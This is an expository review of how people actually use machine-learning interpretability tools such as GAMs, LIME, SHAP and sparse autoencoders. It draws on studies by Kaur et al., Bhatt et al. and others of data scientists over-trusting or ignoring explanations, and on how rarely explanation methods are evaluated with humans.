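# Human-Factors Evaluation of Interpretability Tools: Intended Use and Actual Use

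## What interpretability tools are built for and how their use can go wrong

Interpretability tools, also called explanation tools, are software that presents information about how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. These models learn their behaviour from data, and the most accurate ones often combine so many numbers that even the people who trained them cannot fully trace a prediction. A bank may want to know why its model turned an applicant down, or an engineer may want to check whether a model relies on a quirk of its training data. Researchers have built many tools for purposes like these.

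Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, with roots in cockpits, ships and control rooms. A human-factors evaluation of an interpretability tool assesses the person, the tool and the task together. Proving that an explanation method has some attractive mathematical property, or measuring how fast it runs, does not show whether it helps the user reach a better judgement. A chart that helps a statistician debug a model over an afternoon may be no help to a nurse with thirty seconds to spare.

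In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) divide the tools into glassbox models and post-hoc explainers. Glassbox models are simple enough for people to read directly. Post-hoc explainers produce explanations for models that nobody can read directly, usually called black boxes. A tool's intended use is the question its designers meant it to answer and the user they meant it for. Intended uses differ a good deal, even among tools whose output looks alike.

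### The tools and their questions

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a glassbox model that adds up one curve per input feature. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, which describes a Microsoft software package of that name, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and g is a link function that connects the sum to the scale of the outcome, for instance a probability. To make a prediction, the software looks up the height of each curve at the person's value, adds the heights and converts the total. Users can plot every curve to see, for example, how age affects the prediction across its whole range. This transparency need not reduce accuracy much. On a dataset of 32,561 people with income as the outcome, the package's version of a GAM scored 0.928 on a measure of ranking quality where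 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same as the black-box method LightGBM. The package can also add terms for pairs of features, which raise accuracy further but require the user to read surfaces as well as curves.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a post-hoc explainer for single predictions. LIME is designed for someone who must decide whether to act on a prediction, or whether to deploy a model at all. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has influenza, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge of influenza.

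The software produces such a list by making many copies of the case, each with some parts removed, and running the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in this sum describe how the model behaves near this one case, a property that Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity, so a feature that matters here may matter little in other cases.

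A saliency map does a similar job for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score that a network gives to a class such as "dog". They took the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, so a bright spot on the map marks a place where a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. They warned that a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so it is not a reliable outline of what the network recognised. When they used the maps to locate objects, they added a separate colour-based step to fill in the rest of the object. Their method had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike theirs, was trained on marked object locations.

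Counterfactual explanations are meant for a different user, the person affected by a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank telling an applicant that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned one score for the applicant's actual values and would have returned another if certain values had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues name three aims: to help the person understand the decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what to change to get a better result next time. None of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. However, an engineer who wants to audit the whole model doesn't learn much from one applicant's explanation.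 There are also usually many possible counterfactuals for a case, and the smallest change is not always the most useful, since the applicant may be unable to make it.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, belong to the study of large neural networks such as language models. The internal activity of such a network is a long list of numbers, one per neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed a way to pull the mixture apart. An SAE is a second, smaller piece of machinery that re-expresses the list x as a new list z, usually a longer one, from which it must be able to rebuild the original. One common version trains the SAE to minimise

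‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active entries in z, with λ setting the balance. Because only a few entries are active at a time, each tends to settle on one concept. To find out which, a researcher (or more often another language model) looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label, such as "Byzantine Empire".

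SAEs are an example of a tool that people use for tasks it doesn't suit. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review disappointing results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the network's raw activity. In another, asking a model to bring up a chosen concept worked better than adjusting an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues point out that the researcher names the concept in advance in all these tasks. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to name, such as the qualities of a headline that predict clicks. This distinction fits the published results, but the evidence that SAEs are good at discovery comes from far fewer systematic comparisons than the evidence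 that they offer little advantage when the concept is known.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain ordinary neurons in language models give as sparse a description as SAE features do, which somewhat weakens the original motive for SAEs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also concedes that SAE results need careful interpretation by trained researchers, and introduces a successor whose output is plain text. The text is easier to read but sometimes contains invented details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

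### What a SHAP value means

SHAP is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input feature a number for its share in a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP's numbers account for the difference between the average score the model would give knowing nothing about the case and the score it actually gave.

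Suppose a model uses two features, A and B. Its expected score is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.4 when only B is known, and 0.9 when both are known. The total rise is 0.7. How much of it is due to A depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages A's contribution over every order.

| Order | Rise when A comes in | Rise when B comes in |
|---|---|---|
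| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The SHAP values are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and they add up to 0.7. For any number of features M the rule is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the value for feature i, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is one half each time, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations of this additive form, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the shares add up to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger.

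Removing A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5, although A's SHAP value is only 0.4. Removing B instead lowers the score by 0.4, although B's SHAP value is 0.3. The values differ from the drops because A alone adds 0.3, B alone adds 0.2, and another 0.2 appears only when the model has both. SHAP splits that joint 0.2 equally between the features, but removing either one eliminates all of it. SHAP values divide credit for an existing score and do not predict what a change would do. When a model's features don't act jointly in this way, each SHAP value equals the drop from removing that feature, which may be part of why it is so easy to keep confusing the two.

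Even the drop of 0.5 only measures the effect of withholding A from the model. An applicant who asks about raising their income from £30,000 to £45,000 wants to know what happens when A takes another value, which a counterfactual explanation or the income curve of a GAM can show. Neither shows whether earning more would make the applicant more likely to repay, because both describe the model rather than the world.

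People do use SHAP for these questions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables, believing they have given a clear rationale. The decision-makers who receive the list want to know how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that Shapley values do not naturally suit the goals people have when they ask for explanations, and that fixing the mathematical problems adds new complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning. These criticisms do not contradict Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which shows that only one division of credit meets the three conditions. The theorem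 does not address whether users need a division of credit.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

The terms for such mistakes predate the tools. In a 1997 review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation more than it deserves, for example by failing to monitor it properly or letting it bias decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effects on the people left running it. They thought that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

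*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See say misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate the assumptions on which the automation depends. This description also fits explanation tools. A user who interprets a SHAP value as the effect of changing a feature violates an assumption of the method, probably without noticing.

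Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. They add that trust should be specific, matched to particular functions of a system. Someone may be right to trust SHAP to divide credit among features but not to answer what-if questions.

When an AI system gives advice on individual cases, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who accepts everything it proposes scores 80%, which may be better than they would have done alone. They reject no good advice, but they also accept all 20 errors. Explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice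 from bad, and this person has shown no ability to do so.

Researchers have not settled how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies with objective measures of it and found three different views of the concept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that simple agreement with the AI is a poor measure because it also counts people who would have given the same answer unaided. Some studies test only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone.

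An interpretability tool adds a complication because it gives the user an explanation to rely on as well as the model's prediction. A doctor may be right to distrust a prediction but do so because of a misleading explanation, or may accept a wrong prediction because the explanation looks thorough.

### Where a failure can lie

A bad judgement made with a tool may come from any of four sources, which need different remedies.

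The method may lack the information a user needs. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from their own tool, LIME, which explains how a model classifies an image by keeping some patches of the picture and greying out others. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", it is responding to the tone of the whole picture, which no list of patches can express. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. It counts a feature as irrelevant if it appears in none of the irreducible rules that explain a prediction, meaning rules from which no condition can be removed. The proof shows that such functions exist for any number of features, but not how common they are in practice. Where one does occur, even a careful reader of the chart will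 get the wrong idea.

The display may leave out information that the method has computed. In the SHAP example, the software needed four scores to arrive at its answer, and anyone who sees all four can work out that 0.2 of the rise depends on A and B together. A bar chart of 0.4 and 0.3 omits this. LIME's simple weighted sum may fit the model badly even close to the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how good the fit is and show the estimate to the user. If the screen omits it, an unreliable explanation looks like a reliable one. Showing everything doesn't solve the problem, because when hundreds of features contribute, as they say, no user could reasonably be expected to understand the prediction.

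A user may overlook a problem that the tool plainly displays. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words show that the classifier has learned nothing about religion, but a user who only glances at the chart and remembers the 94% may approve the model anyway. This is a realistic concern, since Kaur and colleagues found that professional data scientists over-trusted such tools.

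It is not always clear whether a failure comes from the display or the user. The display is at fault if no plausible user could get the answer from it. When some users get the answer and others do not, the problem is at least partly in how people read the display. A designer might still fix that problem by changing the display, so identifying the source of a failure does not by itself determine who should fix it.

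Finally, the task may never have needed an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give advertisement servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that work without one. Either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. They argue that explanations become useful when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will take the drug, and an explanation could help a doctor notice this. The same reasoning applies to the SAE results. Someone who only needs to detect a concept they can already name can use simpler methods, and if the SAE does not help them, that does not mean they misread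 it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also classified tests into three levels, which differ in who takes part and what they do. Much later work has taken this classification as its starting point.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with real users doing the task it was built for, or a shortened version of that task. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher counts errors found or decisions improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such tests to include a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. These tests are slow and expensive, and experts have little time for them, but they provide the most direct evidence because they measure how well the tool serves its purpose.

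Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified version of the real task, often called a proxy task. The participants can be members of the public, which makes larger samples affordable. A researcher may ask them which of two explanations is better, what the model will output given an input and an explanation, or what would have to change for the output to be different. Participants can predict the model's output without judging whether it is correct, which is usually the judgement that matters in a real job.

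Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property that is supposed to indicate that a model is understandable, such as a small number of features or a shallow decision tree, and shows that a method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this reasonable for early-stage methods and for classes of model that experiments with people have already validated.

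The levels also differ in which failures they can reveal. A test without people may reveal that a method lacks information, but it cannot show that users overlook what is on the screen. A test with people on a proxy task can reveal an unreadable display or a common misreading. Neither can show that the real job would have gone just as well without an explanation, because both replace the job with something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore ask that the type of test match the claim, so a paper that claims to help doctors should test its method on doctors or on something close to their work. Functionally-grounded tests depend most on other researchers' results, because a simplicity score means little until someone has checked that that kind of simplicity helps a reader, and tests with human participants are scarce.

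## Data scientists observed at work with the tools

Kaur and colleagues were the first to show in detail how far professionals' use of interpretability tools can depart from the intended use. They studied data scientists, the main audience for the study's two tools, GAMs and SHAP. They first interviewed people about what goes wrong in ordinary projects, then watched people work on a dataset that contained those problems, and finally surveyed a larger group to see whether the same behaviour appeared.

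### Faults planted in an income dataset

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about the problems they met when building models. Five of the six kinds of problem they described concerned the data, and the sixth was the difficulty of working out how to improve a model from only a few of its errors. The researchers then built all six into a session based on the Adult Income dataset, which contains US census records from 1994 listing details such as people's age, education and occupation, and whether they earned more than $50,000.

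Eleven data scientists took part in the sessions. Each received a notebook (a document that mixes runnable code with its results) containing the data, a trained model and one tool. Six people had a GAM and five had SHAP, with a printed tutorial for their tool. After exploring freely, they answered ten questions, six of which led towards the problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by (of 11) |
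|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 |
| Data that change over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate values | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two columns with the same information about education | 3 |
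| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). Most people did well on two problems that hardly required the tool. They could doubt that a model from 1994 still works without looking at a chart, and the right response to the 20 errors was to say that 20 are too few. The other four problems were in the data, where the charts should have helped, but the 11 participants noticed an average of only one of these. Even so, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

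The altered ages are the clearest example of what went wrong. The researchers had assigned the age of 38 to one high earner in ten, so the models learned to predict a spike in income at 38. Income doesn't normally spike at a single age, and a data scientist who sees this should ask how missing ages were filled in. One GAM user saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant read the chart correctly, and the chart accurately showed what the model had learned, but the participant mistook that accuracy for a reason to believe the pattern itself.

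A SHAP user ran statistical tests on the data, found that the results matched SHAP's for age, and concluded "All's good!" with a confidence of 7 out of 7. The tests used the same altered ages as the model, so the results were likely to match whether or not the ages were right.

Kaur and colleagues class such cases as misuse. They also saw two cases of disuse. One participant complained that the tool offered a visualisation without any interpretation. Another could not work out how SHAP arrived at its values, noticed that the charts had different scales, and began to wonder whether this was an interpretability tool at all. This participant was right about the scales, which many others missed, causing them to misjudge how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In this respect, the participant who gave up on the tool understood its charts better than those who kept trusting them.

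Some participants also relied on the tools' reputation. One said they did not fully understand SHAP values but reasoned that the tool was popular and must be showing them for a reason. Another assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

### The survey and its scrambled charts

Eleven sessions cannot show how common this behaviour is, so Kaur and colleagues turned to a survey with the same data, models and tools. They received 253 responses and kept 197 after discarding gibberish and copied answers. A random draw placed each respondent in one of four groups:

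- GAM with normal charts (49 people)
- GAM with manipulated charts (51)
- SHAP with normal charts (51)
- SHAP with manipulated charts (46)

The researchers made the manipulated charts by rearranging the feature names so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most, and vice versa. They did this to both the charts of overall importance and the explanations of single predictions. The manipulation should make people doubt the model if they judge it by what its explanation contains, but should make little difference if the mere presence of a professional-looking chart reassures them.

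People who saw manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgement. This scepticism was stronger among GAM users than among SHAP users. However, the manipulation did not change how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or how many of them voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready to deploy, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating. Even the people with normal charts had good reason to give a low rating, because their model had also been trained on data with altered ages.

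The written answers help to explain this. Some respondents looked at the performance figures and relied on their experience with similar numbers. Others made up a story to fit the chart. One person, looking at manipulated charts, wrote that being white and married to a civilian spouse indicates high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, with normal charts, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit. People can easily invent such a story for almost any list of features, so finding one is very weak evidence that the model is sound.

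GAM users did better than SHAP users on four multiple-choice questions about reading the charts, such as which feature was the third most important. They also felt more confident and reported less mental effort. But hardly anyone in the survey could explain what the charts measured, which is not necessary for picking out the third-longest bar. When asked what the score axis represented, 5.6% described it accurately for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for charts of single features and for charts of overall importance. About half did not understand the axis at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. Many others just repeated the axis title.

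More experienced respondents, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some of the relationships were weak, such as the correlation of −0.17 between experience and confidence in the explanations. Exceptions included a respondent with two months' experience of machine learning who worried about the spike in age, and one with four years' experience who saw no warning signs in manipulated charts.

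### How well the design supports the findings

The scoring in the observed sessions was lenient. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or wish to test further, and they asked questions that directed participants to the affected feature, such as one about the relationship between age and income when the age column was faulty. Data scientists don't get such prompts at work, so they may notice even fewer faults there. On the other hand, most participants did not know the dataset and had only one session with it. In a real project, they would have had weeks, and colleagues who knew where the numbers came from.

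All eleven data scientists observed came from a single company and had answered an internal email, so their habits may be specific to that workplace. This is less of a concern for the survey, which also recruited through social media, but its respondents could not explore the data. They saw the results of commands that people in the observed sessions had commonly run, so they could report suspicions but not check them. Their deployment ratings also had no consequences. One respondent wrote that they would deploy the model to see if it worked, which suggests that people sometimes gave a high rating because they thought the model was worth trying, not because they thought it was sound.

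The comparison between the tools has a different weakness, which is that they explained different models. Calculating SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too much computation, so SHAP users received explanations of LightGBM instead. The two models were almost equally accurate (0.904 and 0.907), but models with equal accuracy can learn different patterns. We therefore can't say how much of the GAM users' better scores is due to the charts rather than the model or the tutorial.

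Kaur and colleagues planned 40 comparisons, five for each of eight outcomes, and did not adjust for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant even if nothing had any effect. The fall in confidence when charts were manipulated was far too large to be a false positive of this kind. Deployment ratings showed no change, but with about 100 people seeing each kind of chart, the survey would probably have detected a moderate effect and could easily have missed a small one.

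*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis, closely repeated the original study at the bank ING, observing ten data scientists as they worked with a credit dataset and either GAMs or SHAP. Baghele planted a similar spike by filling in the average value for 10% of the good borrowers in a feature recording how many months an applicant's accounts had been on file. Nine of the ten noticed it, compared with four of eleven in the original study. But they were no better at finding the less visible faults. Only one noticed the duplicate categories, and two noticed the redundant features. None cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it, and they rated the model's readiness for deployment at 2.85 out of 7. Several thought its accuracy was too low, so their caution may have had little to do with the explanations.

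Baghele concluded that disuse was common and misuse was rare, seemingly the opposite of what Kaur and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from how the studies classified behavior. One participant at the bank said that the chart made sense, wondered aloud why it jumped, and then gave the top rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Baghele counted this as disuse because the participant did not use the tool to investigate. It could just as well count as misuse, because the participant accepted a suspicious chart. Only one person coded the transcripts, so the balance between the two categories is uncertain. Both studies found people who noticed something odd and continued anyway.

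### Who uses explanations in organisations, and for what

Neither study shows how explanations are used in everyday work, when other people want something from them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The main users were engineers checking their own models before release, although much of the case for explanations is about the people affected by a decision. Feature attributions, usually Shapley values, were the most common type of explanation.

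Some of these engineers used the tools as intended, with good results. At a company that analyses video of drivers' faces, heatmaps showed that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could learn this from individual videos, but found no useful way to combine heatmaps across 100 million frames.

Other organisations used explanations in ways that made surprises less likely. Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm that explains credit models for financial institutions. Before launch, risk analysts check the Shapley values to make sure the model relies on the same features as a human would. The firm also found that LIME gave unexpected explanations that clashed with human intuition, and it counted this against the method. More generally, organisations treated domain experts' judgement as the standard an explanation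 should meet. This makes sense if the explanation is unreliable, but one purpose of looking inside a model is to find where it departs from expert judgement. An organisation that prefers the method with the fewest surprises may be filtering out the departures it most needs to see.

The same firm had a format for support staff to explain a decision to a customer, along the lines of "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but had not yet shown such explanations to loan applicants. A rejected applicant cannot tell from such a percentage what to do next.

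According to Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, people often want to know what would happen if they changed something. Feature attributions do not show this. The researchers interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for just under an hour each, and sorted the people around a model into three roles: builders, who develop it; breakers, such as doctors or auditors, who look for problems with it; and consumers, who use its output. At one bank, the staff who meet business customers wanted explanations that would help them turn a refused loan into an approved one. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors had little use for a ranking of features they could not act on. An engineer who worked with oil pumps wanted to know why a pump had failed in order to prevent another failure.

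Colleagues' requests explain some misuse of interpretability tools better than carelessness does. When a colleague asks what to change, a data scientist often has only a chart of feature attributions to consult, and the chart seems to answer the question.

Hong and colleagues also found that builders used explanations to win other people's trust. One builder, who had worked on customer models at several large companies, described giving plots to internal auditors so that the auditors could defend the work to their superiors. As the auditors became more comfortable, the builder gained more freedom in choosing models. This can be proper, since an auditor who understands a model can better object to it, but a misleading chart may persuade an auditor just as well as an accurate one. Another interviewee worried that people tend to go along with colleagues who are already enthusiastic about AI,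 and then build further assumptions on top of that.

Many of the same practitioners were uneasy about LIME and SHAP. One found that LIME's results varied greatly between runs, and thought SHAP was more consistent but wasn't sure it was good enough. This seems unlike the over-trust in Kaur's sessions, but many of the interviewees were senior and were recruited through professional contacts and for their experience with interpretability. People may also express doubts in an interview and still accept a chart when they are busy.

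In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers. These people were further from model building, but all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Eleven of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method. Yet all of them used feature attributions to see what was driving a prediction, usually by looking at the top five to eight features. Twenty-four disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and one described constantly worrying about relying on a wrong explanation (misuse) or ignoring a right one (disuse).

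Nearly all of the 26 people interviewed wanted to question the model in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. Lakkaraju and colleagues take this as a reason to build conversational explanation tools. The interviews are good evidence that people find a single fixed chart frustrating, but they do not show that people would make better judgments with a conversational tool. Seventeen of the 26 also wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. This could help if the software matched the method to the question, but users who did not understand the methods would be unlikely to notice a bad choice.

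### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly used "disagreed" to mean that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. One person had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

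To measure this, Krishna and colleagues defined several scores. The simplest, for two explanations A and B, is

feature agreement = |top-k features of A ∩ top-k features of B| / k

If two methods share three of their top five features, the score is 0.6. A stricter score, rank agreement, counts only features that hold the same position in both lists. In a test on a model that classifies news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, ranked the parts of images in nearly the same order.

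They then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they could choose one to rely on or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and a method that multiplies each input by its gradient 7% of the time. To explain their choices, about a third cited the theory behind a method or how recent it was, another third said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

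None of these reasons concerns the question the user wants to answer. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For example, a feature's SHAP value can differ from the effect of removing that feature. The data scientists interviewed partly understood this. All but one of the 25 said that raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features matter most.

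Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handle disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses, or 12 of the 14, showed arbitrary rules or no solution. The study had no correct answers for comparison, so it doesn't establish that those 12 people reached bad conclusions.

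### Newer tools and language models

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, reports that since 2023 practitioners have been adopting interpretability toolkits in their daily work and increasingly tailoring SHAP and LIME explanations to show what matters most to their audience. It also reports that practitioners still lack support in using the tools appropriately. Tailoring an explanation can make a chart more relevant, but it also gives the person who prepares the chart more influence over what everyone else sees.

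The tools have also become easier to use. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts a no-code program for building models, which includes SHAP and two kinds of chart that describe the model as a whole. At least 80% of participants completed each of the five tasks, which involved producing and interpreting explanations. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The participants in Kaur's sessions were also confident, but the model in this study contained no planted faults, so the study does not show whether a satisfied novice would have noticed one.

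Studies of people who examine language models are fewer and smaller. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) observed five PhD students using a tool called SAEfarer to inspect a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. The tool uses a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into 6,144 features, eight of which are active for any given word or piece of a word. Users can rank the features by how often the model is right or wrong when each feature is active. The students all did research on interpretability and knew about sparse autoencoders. They practised on a different model, then explored the news model for 30 minutes.

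The students soon ran into the limits of SAEfarer's display, which showed only a few words around the point where a feature was most active. Some found features associated with many errors and thought the model's confusion looked reasonable, but without the full article they could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. The tool also let them paste in text to test what activates a feature, but a snippet from the examples could give a different result from the original because words outside the snippet had also affected the feature. Some students doubted the quality of the sparse autoencoder itself. Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to know how to improve the tool and did not score the students' conclusions about the model.

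*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a similar tool and a study with 12 computer science students, which also focused on the tool's usability and helpfulness. Such tools let users catch a mistaken first impression of a feature. In one example, a user looking for features related to superheroes tested a promising one and found that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules. *PatchLens* (2026) goes further by testing what non-experts understand after using one of two teaching tools and comparing this with how well they think they understand. But it tests their understanding of how language models generate text in general, not whether they can reach a correct conclusion about a particular model.

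### What watching people cannot settle

Observing people at work is a good way to find out how they misuse a tool. If Kaur and colleagues had only counted wrong answers, they could not have distinguished the GAM user who accepted the spike at 38 from someone who never saw it. Making the spike more prominent might help someone who missed it, but not someone who saw it and decided it made sense. The interviews also describe pressures that lead people to use a tool beyond its purpose, such as a sales representative wanting a loan approved or an auditor needing a plot to show a superior.

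Observing people use a tool cannot show whether they would have done better without it. Four of the eleven participants noticed the altered ages. If eleven similar people had received only the data and the model's accuracy, and none had noticed, the tool would have helped, despite all the misuse. If eight of them had noticed, perhaps because a simple count of people at each age showed too many at 38, the tool would have made things worse. The survey does not settle this either, because all four groups had charts. Settling it requires a comparison with people who work without the tool, which Kaur and others made in a controlled experiment published in 2024.

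## How explanation tools are usually tested, and on whom

Most papers on explanation methods involve no human participants, and few published evaluations compare people who have an explanation tool with people who do not. When researchers do test a tool with people, they often recruit online workers or students and give them a simplified task instead of the job the tool is supposed to support.

### How many papers include a human study

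Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts use the abbreviation XAI (explainable AI) or have a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They kept only the 253 in which "human" or "user" comes just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". After reading these, they excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some kind of study with people.

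The figure is probably too low, because the second search misses many human studies. "Study" is not among its search words, so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" does not count. The search also misses the preprint abstract of the apartment-price experiments described below, which had 3,800 participants. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a test with people. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five included a test of its method with users. The true share may therefore be many times higher than 0.7%, though still a minority.

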